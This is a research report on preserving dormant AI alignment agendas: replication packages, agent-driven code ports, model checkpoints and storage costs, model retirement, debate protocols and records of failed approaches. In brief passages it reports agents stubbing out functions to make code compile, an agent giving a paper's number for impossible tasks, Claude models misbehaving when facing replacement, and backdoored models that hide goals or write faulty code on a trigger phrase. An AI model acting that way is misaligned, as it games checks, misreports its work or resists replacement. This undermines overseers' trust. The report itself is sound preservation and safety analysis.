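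Machine-learning papers that weren't selected in that way are much harder to reproduce. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, along with whatever their authors had released. Each agent had up to 96 hours on an H100 GPU to reproduce one central result from each paper within a set tolerance. When code, data and model weights were all available, the best agent reproduced 41% of the papers. It reproduced 27% when the weights were missing, and the best rate without code was 15%.

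The drop from 41% to 15% suggests that archives still help agents a great deal, but it is a rough measure of their effect. Each group contained a different set of only 33 or 34 papers, and authors who release less may also describe their work less clearly. Each agent tried each paper once. Stronger models than the four tested (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2) would probably do better in every group.

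PaperBench, an older benchmark, tests the case where the code is gone. Agents must rebuild 20 papers from scratch, and their work is graded against detailed criteria written with the original authors. Alizadeh and colleagues quote a best score of 27% for an agent and 41% for human experts, so people also find this hard. The agent's score comes from the benchmark's original 2025 results and is probably out of date. Salunkhe and colleagues mention a long-running human effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code.

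### A large port by agents

In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026), who created Bun, reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that up to 64 agents working at once converted 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. The work would have cost about $165,000 at standard prices, or roughly 31 cents a line. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

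The agents had a very good way to check their work. Bun's tests, which made more than a million individual checks, were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. For each piece of code, one agent wrote the translation and at least two others looked for faults in it. At one stage, agents told to make the code compile replaced the difficult functions with empty ones, and Sumner had to change their instructions.

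The port passed every test but introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in Zig and Rust but behaved differently, much like epsilon in Adam. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check that Zig always ran. Rust left the check, and the step with it, out of release builds, so the fault never appeared in the debug builds that developers use.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a model that Anthropic had not released. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the copy of Claude Code on his computer, which is some outside evidence that the port works.

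Research code is usually much smaller. At 31 cents a line, porting 5,000 lines would cost about $1,500. But that rate may not apply, because research code seldom has thorough tests and its correct output is often a range of values. Sumner also knew the program thoroughly. He spent three hours working out translation rules with the model before it wrote any code, then supervised the agents for most of the 11 days. A dormant agenda may have nobody who knows its code well enough to do this.

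### From working code to new research

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents open research questions to work on. The agents could do the engineering but could not produce good papers. They repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a script that reproduced all their results. Most of the collaborators the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

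One of the two projects was close to alignment. It tested whether researchers could break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. David Africa, who co-wrote the original study, found the agent's experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand", and thought the agent had picked its main traits by hand without a good reason. Newcomers would not learn to make such choices well from a working port.

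A funder who relies on future agents to revive an agenda also takes the risk that their developers won't allow it. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited what it could do in frontier AI research.

### Do agents make replication packages unnecessary?

Agents can often work out how to install and run a program, so detailed instructions and tidy code matter less than they did. A pinned environment also matters less to newcomers whose agents can repair or port the code. A funder might therefore conclude from these results that packages are no longer worth paying for, which is partly right.

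But an agent cannot recover a lost dataset, and Hugging Face could not do so by hand either. An agent also cannot recover human judgements or hosted-model answers that nobody saved. The funder would also be betting that agents will cope with code much older than the code in these benchmarks.

The opposite conclusion is that agents make raw records, reference outputs and tests more valuable. When porting takes little work, the main work left is checking whether the port is right, and agents are poor judges of that. Nadgir and colleagues asked five agents how confident they were in their answers. The agents were right 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence predicted which answers were right no better than chance. Agents that repaired the original code succeeded 95% of the time, against 68% for those that gave up on it and rewrote it. The gap was about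 the same on tasks where agents had tried both approaches, so task difficulty probably doesn't explain all of it.

This second conclusion has better support, though nobody appears to have tested it directly by giving agents the same port with and without reference outputs. Having the reference outputs is also not enough. In the study by Salunkhe and colleagues, the most common mistake, made in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper, which every agent had. Failed attempts used only 29% of their GPU budget on average, so most of the agents had enough left to check.

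Reference outputs can also do harm. Alizadeh and colleagues included ten tasks that were impossible because code or data was missing. Claude Code recognized that all ten were impossible when it had only the replication materials. When it also had the published paper, it recognized 63% and tended to give the paper's number for the rest. An archive should therefore let agents use the recorded batch to find faults while they work, but keep the final results in a separate file that only the people checking the port can open. Unpublished raw outputs are especially useful for this check, because an agent can't have seen them in the paper or in its training data.

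In the reward-learning example from the previous section, the full package took an estimated 30 hours. Tidying the code and trying the package on a clean machine took 11 of them, and agents could do much of that work. Funders should be more reluctant to cut the 13 hours spent saving the data, settings, raw outputs and tolerances, and writing the short test. The remaining six hours went on the environment and are still worth funding, because newcomers can fill gaps in the reference outputs only by running the original code.

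## Preserving the models a research programme studied

Newcomers who have ported an agenda's code may still be unable to continue its work because they lack the models the original team studied. This mainly affects experimental agendas, whose results are mostly claims about particular models.

### Which files to keep

The best public example of preserved research models is Pythia, a suite of 16 language models from EleutherAI, a group that does open AI research. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) saved 154 checkpoints of each model and published them with the training data, the code and a tool that reconstructs the order in which the data was used in training.

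The team should save at least the final weights, so that newcomers can give the model new prompts, examine its internal activity and train it further. Newcomers also need the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces and gives each one a number. A model produces nonsense if it gets numbers from the wrong tokenizer. The tokenizer file is only a few megabytes, so it is easy to overlook. For a chat model, the team should also save the system prompt and the markers that separate the user's text from the model's.

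Intermediate checkpoints let researchers see when a behaviour appeared. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) searched all 154 checkpoints of Pythia models for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out one task, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is". It left out OLMo, another open suite, because some of its checkpoints were missing at the time. Alignment researchers could use the same method to see whether a model's deceptive answers appeared gradually or all at once.

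The optimizer state is the data a training algorithm carries from one step to the next, which for Adam is mainly two running averages. Researchers who have it can resume training almost as if it had never stopped, and test the effect of a single change. Biderman and colleagues did this to study gender bias. They repeated the last 7% of training for four models, using the same text in the same order but replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones. All four models then gave fewer stereotyped answers on a test that links pronouns to occupations. The largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring stereotyped answers to favouring the opposite.

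That experiment also needed the data order, as did a test of whether models remember best what they saw last. Biderman and colleagues found that memorized passages were spread about evenly through training, so the order made little difference to memorization. A list of the order takes a few kilobytes for a research model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples, and newcomers could use it to see which examples came just before a change in behaviour.

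Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, often with tools trained on that model alone. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, which researchers label. It generally won't work on another model, and a second autoencoder trained on the same model may find different features. If a paper reports that feature 4,112 is active when the model lies, newcomers need that autoencoder, its labels and a note of which layer of the model it reads.

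The hardest models to replace are probably those that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. A team might train a model to hide a goal, or to write faulty code whenever it sees a certain phrase, and then test whether a detection method catches it. Retraining on the same data could produce a model that hides its goal less well, which would make a new detection method look better than it is. Newcomers need the original model to compare their method fairly with older ones. They also need the base model it came from, and ideally a second model trained the same way on harmless data.

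Even a carefully published model suite can contain faults. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) excluded the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model because its checkpoints might not match its published data order. A team can check for this mismatch before archiving by measuring a checkpoint's prediction error on the next batch in the published order and comparing the result with the training log.

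Other faults appear only with use. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) ran every Pythia model with 4-byte numbers because of a known problem with the 2-byte format in which EleutherAI had trained them. Names can also mislead. Biderman and colleagues renamed all the models in January 2023, changing 13B to 12B, for example, and that March they replaced the first versions with retrained ones. They kept the first versions at a separate address so that earlier studies could still be repeated. An archive needs a permanent identifier for each model and a list of known faults that people can add to later.

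### What storage costs

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, so 154 checkpoints take up about 2.2 terabytes. Storing one copy of each would cost about $520 a year at $0.02 per gigabyte per month.

Current prices are mostly a little lower. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* lists $12 per terabyte a month for public files and $18 for private ones, beyond the storage included with a paid account. Deep archive storage, where files take hours to retrieve, costs far less, at about $1 per terabyte a month from Amazon, according to Kanani (2026) in *AWS S3 Glacier Pricing in 2026*.

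A checkpoint with the full training state is about six times as large as one with only the 2-byte weights. A common setup with Adam stores three 4-byte numbers for every parameter: a precise copy of the weight and two running averages. That comes to 84 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model. The 2-byte weights don't need to be saved separately, because rounding the precise copies reproduces them.

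| One copy, 7-billion-parameter model | Size | Public, per year | Private, per year | Deep archive, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | 14 GB | $2 | $3 | $0.17 |
| Weights at 154 checkpoints | 2.2 TB | $310 | $466 | $26 |
| Full training state at 154 checkpoints | 12.9 TB | $1,863 | $2,794 | $154 |
| Weights at 20 checkpoints, full training state at 4 | 0.6 TB | $89 | $133 | $7 |

According to Kanani, retrieving 10 terabytes from a deep archive costs an extra $200 and takes 12 hours. Restoring the full training state at all 154 checkpoints would therefore cost about $260, plus any charge for downloading it from Amazon. Deep archives suit a dormant agenda because its files may sit untouched for years.

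Hugging Face's individual paid account includes up to 10 terabytes of public storage, so a researcher might publish all 154 sets of weights at no extra charge. But the company asks that large uploads be as useful to the community as possible, which it judges by likes and downloads, and models from a dormant agenda would get few of either. Hugging Face also offers storage "buckets" intended for checkpoints and optimizer states. These don't keep old versions of a file, so they suit a training run better than an archive, where an accidental overwrite could destroy the only copy.

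### Keeping fewer checkpoints

Few studies need every checkpoint. The circuits study used all 154, but *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* used 96 and *Language Model Behavioral Phases* used 20. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) ran most of its experiments on seven, because running them on all the checkpoints would have taken too much compute.

A team can't know in advance which checkpoints will matter. Biderman and colleagues found that larger models began to do better on questions about terms common in their training data only after 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. Someone who had kept only the early and final checkpoints would have seen this change but not known when it happened. It therefore makes sense to keep many checkpoints from the start, when models change fastest, and evenly spaced ones after that. The 20 checkpoints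 in *Language Model Behavioral Phases* were at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, roughly doubling each time, which leaves wide gaps late in training.

For a single 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weights from 154 checkpoints to 20 saves about $400 a year in private storage. Moving all 154 to a deep archive instead saves slightly more without deleting any. Choosing which checkpoints to keep matters more for full training states and larger models. A 70-billion-parameter model would need ten times the space, and keeping its full training state at every checkpoint would cost about $25,000 a year in private storage, even with Hugging Face's volume discount.

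### What retraining and running cost

Biderman and colleagues used 33,500 A100 GPU-hours to train the 6.9-billion-parameter model. They estimated that training the suite with 25 random seeds would cost about $10 million. If they meant one model of each size per seed, this implies about $3 per GPU-hour, or about $100,000 to train the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The same amount would pay for private storage of that model's 154 sets of weights for more than 200 years.

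Few alignment teams train a model of that size from scratch. They usually fine-tune an existing one, which might take ten GPU hours and cost $30, about as much as ten years of private storage for the resulting weights. Storing the fine-tuned model therefore saves little money, and the reason to keep it is that retraining may not produce the same behaviour. Many teams fine-tune by adding a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and leaving the base model unchanged. If each adapter is 1% of the base model's size, 100 adapters take up as much space as the base model.

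Keeping a model running costs much more than storing it. A 7-billion-parameter model fits on one GPU, which costs about $26,000 a year to rent continuously at $3 an hour. A researcher who rents the GPU for only 100 hours pays $300. An archive should therefore store the weights and let newcomers rent a GPU when they need one, provided they can still load the files with the archived software.

Companies cite the cost of running models as a reason to retire them. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. A reader commenting on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* objected that running an old model once a month would take negligible computing power, unless its software was hard to set up. The company was describing a service for customers,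 who expect an answer within seconds at any hour, but a researcher can wait a day for somebody to load the model.

### When a company owns the model

If an agenda studied a closed model, which people can use only through its developer's service, the team has no weights to archive. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, its family of code-writing models, including code-davinci-002. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 computer science papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, probably an undercount. Without the model, independent researchers could not check these papers' results or build on them. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* reported that the suggested replacement was supposed to be better at programming. But if a researcher gets a different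 result with a new model, they can't tell whether the paper was wrong or the models differ.

After complaints, OpenAI said that researchers could apply for access. AI Snake Oil criticized the offer because OpenAI didn't say who would qualify, how long a decision would take or when access would end. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a 15-minute fault that June, which shows that the model was still running after its announced end date. Nobody appears to have counted how many of the 96 papers others couldn't check because of the withdrawal, so its effect on research is unknown.

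Models used in published research are now routinely retired. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) examined 5,242 papers that named a specific language model in their abstracts. Of 8,931 model mentions, 42% referred to models that had been retired by publication or were due to be retired within two years. A third of the papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after Anthropic had retired it. These are biomedical papers, and nobody has made the same count for alignment. Losing a model may do more harm in alignment, where the model is often the subject of the study and not just a tool.

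Researchers can lose the chance to investigate their own mistakes when the models they studied disappear. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) checked the 15 models it named and found that ten were no longer available. Some of the models had failed in the original tests, and the researchers could no longer establish whether the models, the company hosting them or their own software had caused the failures.

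Notice periods for model retirements have become longer since 2023 but are still short for a research project. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) reports that OpenAI promises at least six months for its main models and as little as two weeks for previews, and that Anthropic promises at least 60 days. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, o1 and several others on 23 October 2026. Kim also estimates that developers of open-source applications made 82% of their changes to replace a retired model after it was shut down. If developers with working products rarely act in time, a funder shouldn't expect the former members of a dormant agenda to run their last experiments during the notice period.

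Customers who fine-tuned a model at OpenAI can run it only until the company deprecates the base model, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. From 6 January 2027, even active customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs. A team that studied misbehaviour in models it had fine-tuned at OpenAI will then be unable to retrain them there, even while the originals still run.

The best protection is to repeat the main experiment on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, before the team breaks up. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend such models for work that has to remain reproducible, with the weights archived alongside the paper. If the finding holds, newcomers have a model they can study without anyone's permission. They should also know if it fails to replicate, because the finding may depend on something peculiar to the closed model. Either way, the replication package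 should include every output from the closed model.

### Stored weights and usable weights

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of all models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason it gave was that retirement restricts research on past models. The others were users' attachment to particular models, the models' possible welfare, and safety, because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Anthropic also said it would interview each model before retirement and keep the transcript.

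The promise removes the risk that Anthropic will delete a released model to save space. But it mentions only weights, so the company doesn't have to keep optimizer states, data orders or intermediate checkpoints. It probably doesn't cover most of the models that its researchers train to misbehave, because few of those are in significant internal use. It would also lapse if the company closed.

It also doesn't give outsiders any access. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that requests to retired models fail and that researchers lose access to them, although the company hopes to make past models available again at some point. Until Anthropic changes its policy, a retired model is no more useful to an outside researcher than a deleted one.

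Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its chat service and to developers who apply. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company intends to grant these applications liberally, partly because many researchers find the model interesting. The update makes no such commitment for other models.

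Even with Opus 3, outsiders can only send text and read the replies. That is enough to repeat a survey of how often the model refuses a request, but researchers who want to look for a circuit, train a sparse autoencoder or alter the model need its weights, or somebody at Anthropic willing to run the experiment for them. A funder should therefore ask what kind of access an agenda needs before accepting a company's promise as preservation.

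### Whether old models are worth studying

Researchers may learn little about current models from old ones, which would weaken the case for preserving them. For example, a team that studied deception in a small model from 2023 may have found a quirk that disappeared with better training.

Some evidence counts against this objection. The circuits study and the study of behavioural phases both found patterns that hold across models of different sizes, and the second also compared different designs and training data. But both examined small models, with at most 12 billion parameters, and the circuits study used simple tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject. Neither shows that deception works the same way in old and new models. One result from Biderman and colleagues also supports the objection, because the link between accuracy and how common a term is appeared only in models with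 at least 2.8 billion parameters. Researchers with only smaller models would have missed it.

Newcomers to a dormant agenda need the old model as a control. Suppose they apply an old detection method to a current model and find nothing. The method may not work on current models, or they may have made a mistake in porting it. If the ported method still works on the old model, a mistake is much less likely. This control is useful even if the two models don't resemble each other, and it requires only the final weights. The case for keeping every intermediate checkpoint depends much more on whether lessons from old models carry over to current ones.

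### Models that are unsafe to publish

Some models are dangerous to keep. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, argues that Anthropic should not have made its promise to preserve model weights unconditional. He thinks tests before release are unreliable, because a capable model may hide what it can do and because people have discovered new abilities in models months after release. A company could therefore find that a model already in use is extremely good at, for example, designing biological weapons. If it shuts the model down but keeps the weights, somebody could steal them, or an AI system could copy them out.

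In a comment on the article, a reader suggests keeping such a model offline in a high-security facility, where safety researchers could study it until a fixed deletion date. This would make theft over a network much harder, though it wouldn't stop a dishonest staff member. Deletion also gives up the model's value as insurance, so it is reasonable only if the danger is severe.

Most models in an alignment archive are far less dangerous than this. A model's danger depends on how much it adds to what people can already do with public models. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to flatter its users adds almost nothing, while a near-frontier model stripped of its safety training could add a great deal. Withholding a small fine-tuned model's weights makes little sense if its training data is published, because anyone could use the data to make a similar model within hours.

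Somebody might build a product on a model without knowing that researchers had trained it to write faulty code when a prompt contains a certain phrase, so its name and description should make this plain. Models can also repeat passages from their training data, so a team shouldn't publish one trained on private conversations.

The archive can restrict access to models that are too risky to publish but still worth studying. It can let approved researchers download the weights after signing an agreement, which allows any experiment, but the archive can't get the files back. Alternatively, it can keep the weights on its own machine, run the code that researchers send in and return only the results. The weights then stay in one place, but a staff member has to check the code and what leaves the machine, and their time will probably cost more than the GPU.

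Either arrangement can fail as OpenAI's offer to Codex researchers did, with no clear criteria and no assurance that access would last. Before it disbands, the team should write down who may apply, what they may do with the model, how soon they will get an answer and when somebody will next review the restrictions. The people who trained the model know best what it can do, and a cautious custodian who has to guess will probably refuse access.

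## Written records of open problems and failed approaches

Code, data and models let newcomers repeat what the original team did. To continue an agenda, they also need to know which problems are still open and which approaches have already failed. The original researchers usually know both when they leave, but published papers contain little of either.

### Recording an open problem

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that funds alignment research, publishes lists of problems for outsiders to solve. Each entry in AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* has a summary, a paragraph on why the problem matters and suggested further reading, and nearly all include subproblems. Some subproblems are precise. In one, a certain proof relies on an exponential-time algorithm, and the task is to prove that this is necessary or find a counterexample. Others, such as "Are there good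 protocols for training a prover?", don't specify what would be good enough.

AISI's lists are for a live field, where people can ask each other for missing details. A dormant agenda needs fuller entries, each with:

- a statement of the problem that newcomers can understand without asking anyone
- the reason it matters, including which other parts of the agenda depend on it
- partial results, with the assumptions behind each one
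- what would count as a solution, including a negative one, such as a proof that the problem cannot be solved

AISI's format has no place for failed attempts, so the partial results should link to separate entries for those. The team should also rank the problems, because readers of an archive could mistake detail for importance. AISI's *Our priority research areas* warns that some fields have more detail mainly because AISI and its collaborators have worked on them.

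### What happened to one recorded problem

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems argue over an answer by breaking it into smaller claims, then breaking down one of those, until they reach a claim simple enough for a human to judge. The hope was that a dishonest debater would always have to defend a false claim somewhere, and that an honest opponent could lead the judge to it.

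*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports tests of debate in which people debated and judged answers to physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses a very large number that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can argue that it has no factor below some value X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which without factoring the number. The dishonest debater can then split each claim again. In a version they work out in formal logic, each round doubles the number of claims but leaves only one false. After ten rounds, a judge who checks one claim at random has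 a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the flaw. An honest argument looks almost the same to the judge, because all its claims are correct.

The post is a good record, with worked examples and a general recipe for building such arguments. The team states plainly that it has no fix. It also lists ten earlier difficulties and how it dealt with each. For example, judges recruited online often judged poorly, so the team screened them with a reasoning test. But parts of the record have become hard to access. Readers commented that one linked document was private and that another link denied them permission. One reader could not find a promised follow-up post, and another asked for the dataset, apparently without getting a reply.

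*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoided the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument, so its method can't handle questions whose arguments are too long to write. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) went back to breaking claims down. One AI system, Alice, divides a claim into subclaims, and another, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice picks an estimate that she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. Bob only needs estimates that Alice cannot tell from the truth, so he no longer has to find the flaw in a dishonest argument. The paper proves that he can produce such estimates with not much more computation than Alice uses.

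The protocol gives Alice no reason to lie, but even with a true answer she loses unless she can find a stable argument for it, meaning one in which small errors about the subclaims don't overturn the conclusion.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, no more than half do, so she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob checks a random paper from her two thirds, he has at least a (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4 chance of catching a lie. If she says instead that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false report could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules let him object that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses.

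Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses the human judge only as a source of answers can do substantially better. A proof like this is the best kind of failure record, because it rules out a whole class of attempts and shows newcomers which assumption they would have to drop.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the original problem the 2025 protocol solves. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarized the paper for an online forum. In the comments, Barnes praised the mathematics but said she didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her original post. She had wanted a way to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and the protocol rejects both if they are unstable. Jacob Pfau thought most people who knew about the problem should count the paper as a significant advance. The 2020 post described an overall goal for debate, but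 the disagreement would have been easier to settle if it had also included a sentence on how to test whether someone had solved this particular problem.

An entry for the problem as it stands now might read:

| Field | Entry, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Problem | For which questions can a debater who knows the right answer find a stable argument for it, with a realistic amount of computation? |
| Why it matters | The current protocols reject true answers that have no stable argument. If most important questions are like this, debate cannot be used to supervise AI systems on them. |
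| Partial results | Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that stable arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports the answer. Nobody knows how often this is true in practice. Li and colleagues show that handling less stable arguments more cheaply would require using more than the judge's answers. |
| What would count as a solution | A proof that stable arguments exist under a weaker condition than independent evidence, or a test on realistic questions that shows how often debaters can find them. A proof that an important class of questions has no stable arguments would settle part of the problem. |

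### Whether the record did the work

This case is weak evidence that archives work, because many of the same people were involved throughout. Irving helped propose debate, had raised the general problem before 2020, commented on drafts of the 2020 post, and co-wrote the 2023 and 2025 papers. Barnes discussed the 2025 protocol with Irving. The agenda was never dormant, and Irving could have done his part without a written record.

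The record still seems to have helped. In their 2020 post, Barnes and Christiano wrote that people could trust a large argument only if it would take many flaws to make it wrong. This is close to the later idea of stability, and Brown-Cohen and Irving credit the post with discussing the need for it.

Three newcomers, Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun and Lijie Chen, also found and fixed an error in the main theorem of the first 2025 preprint. The error came from the way the preprint defined stability. The corrected version, dated July 2026, lists them as authors. They then wrote the 2026 paper with Brown-Cohen, without Irving or either author of the 2020 post. But Brown-Cohen had worked on the problem since at least 2023, so the newcomers did not have to rely on the written work alone.

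An archive with only the first preprint would have given newcomers a faulty theorem, so a custodian needs a way to add corrections after the original team has left.

### Recording a failed approach

An entry for a failed approach should state what the team tried, what it assumed, how the approach failed, and how sure the team is about the cause. A 2025 post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind includes most of this for sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features. The team had put a lot of work into them and wanted to know whether they helped with the practical task of recognizing harmful requests to a chatbot.

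The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity directly. The team compared it with probes that could read only a few of the autoencoder's features. Its findings would fit into an entry like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the team tried | Probes using between 1 and 50 features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model. The team trained them on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, some with jailbreaks (text meant to get round a model's safety training) that were not in the training set. |
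| Assumptions | Harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, and the autoencoder has a feature for each. A probe that reads only those features should ignore accidental patterns and so cope better with unfamiliar prompts. |
| How it failed | The linear probe was almost perfect on unfamiliar prompts. Probes with one feature did much worse, even on the training prompts. Those with about 20 did well on familiar prompts but less well on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap. |
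| How sure the team is | Confident that linear probes do better on this task, unsure why, and unwilling to rule out other uses. |
| When to try again | When a new kind of autoencoder misses fewer concepts, or beats a well-built simple method on a task that matters. |

The last field is an addition to the basic four. Smith and colleagues said they might return to the method if they found an important and tractable direction or if others made progress on its main faults. An entry should state its condition more specifically than this, so that newcomers can tell whether it has been met.

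The post is especially useful because the team gives several explanations for the failure that would lead to different next steps. If harmful intent is not a simple combination of concepts, even a perfect autoencoder would fail at this task. If the autoencoders learned the right concepts badly or missed some, better training might help. If they represented accidental patterns as well as genuine ones, removing the features for the accidental patterns might be enough. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true.

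Later work can help newcomers choose between these explanations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known true features and found that they recovered only 9% of those features. This makes missing concepts a more likely explanation, though artificial data may not resemble what happens inside a language model.

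Smith and colleagues also mention that they had used the autoencoders to find flaws in their training data, such as questions appearing only in the harmless examples. This counts against their conclusion, because fixing these flaws helped the linear probes too, which made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

The post has gaps as an archive entry. The team calls the remaining difference on unfamiliar prompts distinct in one place and small in another, and shows the scores only in charts. Part of the test data came from an internal Google dataset that outsiders can't get. A reminder to add a cross-reference is still in the published text. The team could have quickly fixed, or at least explained, each of these while the project was running.

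### Why few researchers publish failures

The Google DeepMind team published these results informally because it did not think they would make a good paper. An earlier update from Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers used the same format, a series of short write-ups, for replications, negative results and other work that did not yet meet their standard for a paper. A funder could accept such write-ups and spare researchers the work of turning each failure into a paper.

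Hoping for a good result also makes failures harder to see. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could match several apparent successes of sparse autoencoders. The researchers had wanted the autoencoders to outperform other methods, and in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* they describe how they repeatedly believed promising results until they tried hard to find a strong alternative. A team that skipped that search would have published the results as successes.

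*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also notes that others had published few negative results about using the method in practice. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite the paper as one reason for turning to other work. However, the two teams' negative results are less independent than they look, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

Weak tests can also hide failures. In the comments on the prover-estimator post, Irving wrote that later experiments on debate and similar methods had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. If a team reports no sign of a problem, the entry should therefore record how many cases the team examined and how thoroughly.

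### What outsiders can learn about MIRI's unpublished work

MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirms that the institute's policy of secrecy by default applied to its research overall. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought adopting the policy was useful, if only because it would show others what such a policy leads to.

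Outsiders could not write a proper failure entry for the programme MIRI started in 2017, because MIRI's *2018 Update* gives its broad aims but does not describe any system the researchers built or experiment they ran. The researchers hoped to find a more transparent alternative to gradient descent, as well as parts of thinking that a program could carry out in a way people could follow. They were also running experiments on alignment problems deeper than any that others had tried on a computer.

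Outsiders know more about the programme's assumptions. The update explains why MIRI thought that confusion about basic concepts was the main obstacle to alignment. But MIRI's 2020 account did not settle why the programme failed, so newcomers could start one with the same aims but would have no way to avoid the same mistakes.

MIRI's published work is much easier to revive. For example, anyone can still study and extend logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

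### What it took to rescue Arbital

People may not be able to read a published record years later. Arbital's alignment articles had become hard to reach by the time the LessWrong team and MIRI moved them in February 2025.

Arbital had features that LessWrong lacked, such as alternative versions of an article for readers with different backgrounds. Besides copying Arbital's text, the LessWrong team redesigned its wiki pages to accommodate some of these features. It also selected what it considered the best of Yudkowsky's articles, so that readers would know where to start.

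A team about to disband can avoid most of this work by storing its entries as plain text files, with an index that marks the most important ones. It should put essential material in the archive itself, because links are often the first part of a record to fail.

### Objections to written records

Researchers may be wrong about why their approach failed. Smith and colleagues expected the probes with few features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, but afterwards they were no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have an advantage. If they had recorded only their best guess at the cause, newcomers might have accepted a wrong explanation. An entry should record observations separately from explanations and give a rough probability for each rival explanation, so that newcomers can reinterpret the results without repeating the experiments.

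A record of a failed approach may also discourage people from trying it again when they should. Barnes and Christiano thought obfuscated arguments might also limit iterated amplification, a related method that breaks hard questions into easier ones. A reader later asked whether this was the main reason interest in the method had declined, but nobody answered in the comments. There appears to be no study of how often such records discourage people. Work on debate continued, perhaps because the record described exactly which arguments caused trouble. A vague note that an approach "didn't work" is more likely to deter good attempts, since readers can't tell whether their idea is different.

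Some results may be too dangerous to publish, which was one of MIRI's reasons for secrecy. However, MIRI generally released a result only when it expected a specific safety benefit. Few failed approaches would pass that test, because they would mainly benefit a future team that may never exist. Reviewing each result for danger is a reasonable alternative. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalls that the institute tried to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. A team can give the custodian a sealed copy of anything that fails the review, and publish only its topic, its date and the conditions for opening it.

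### How long the writing takes

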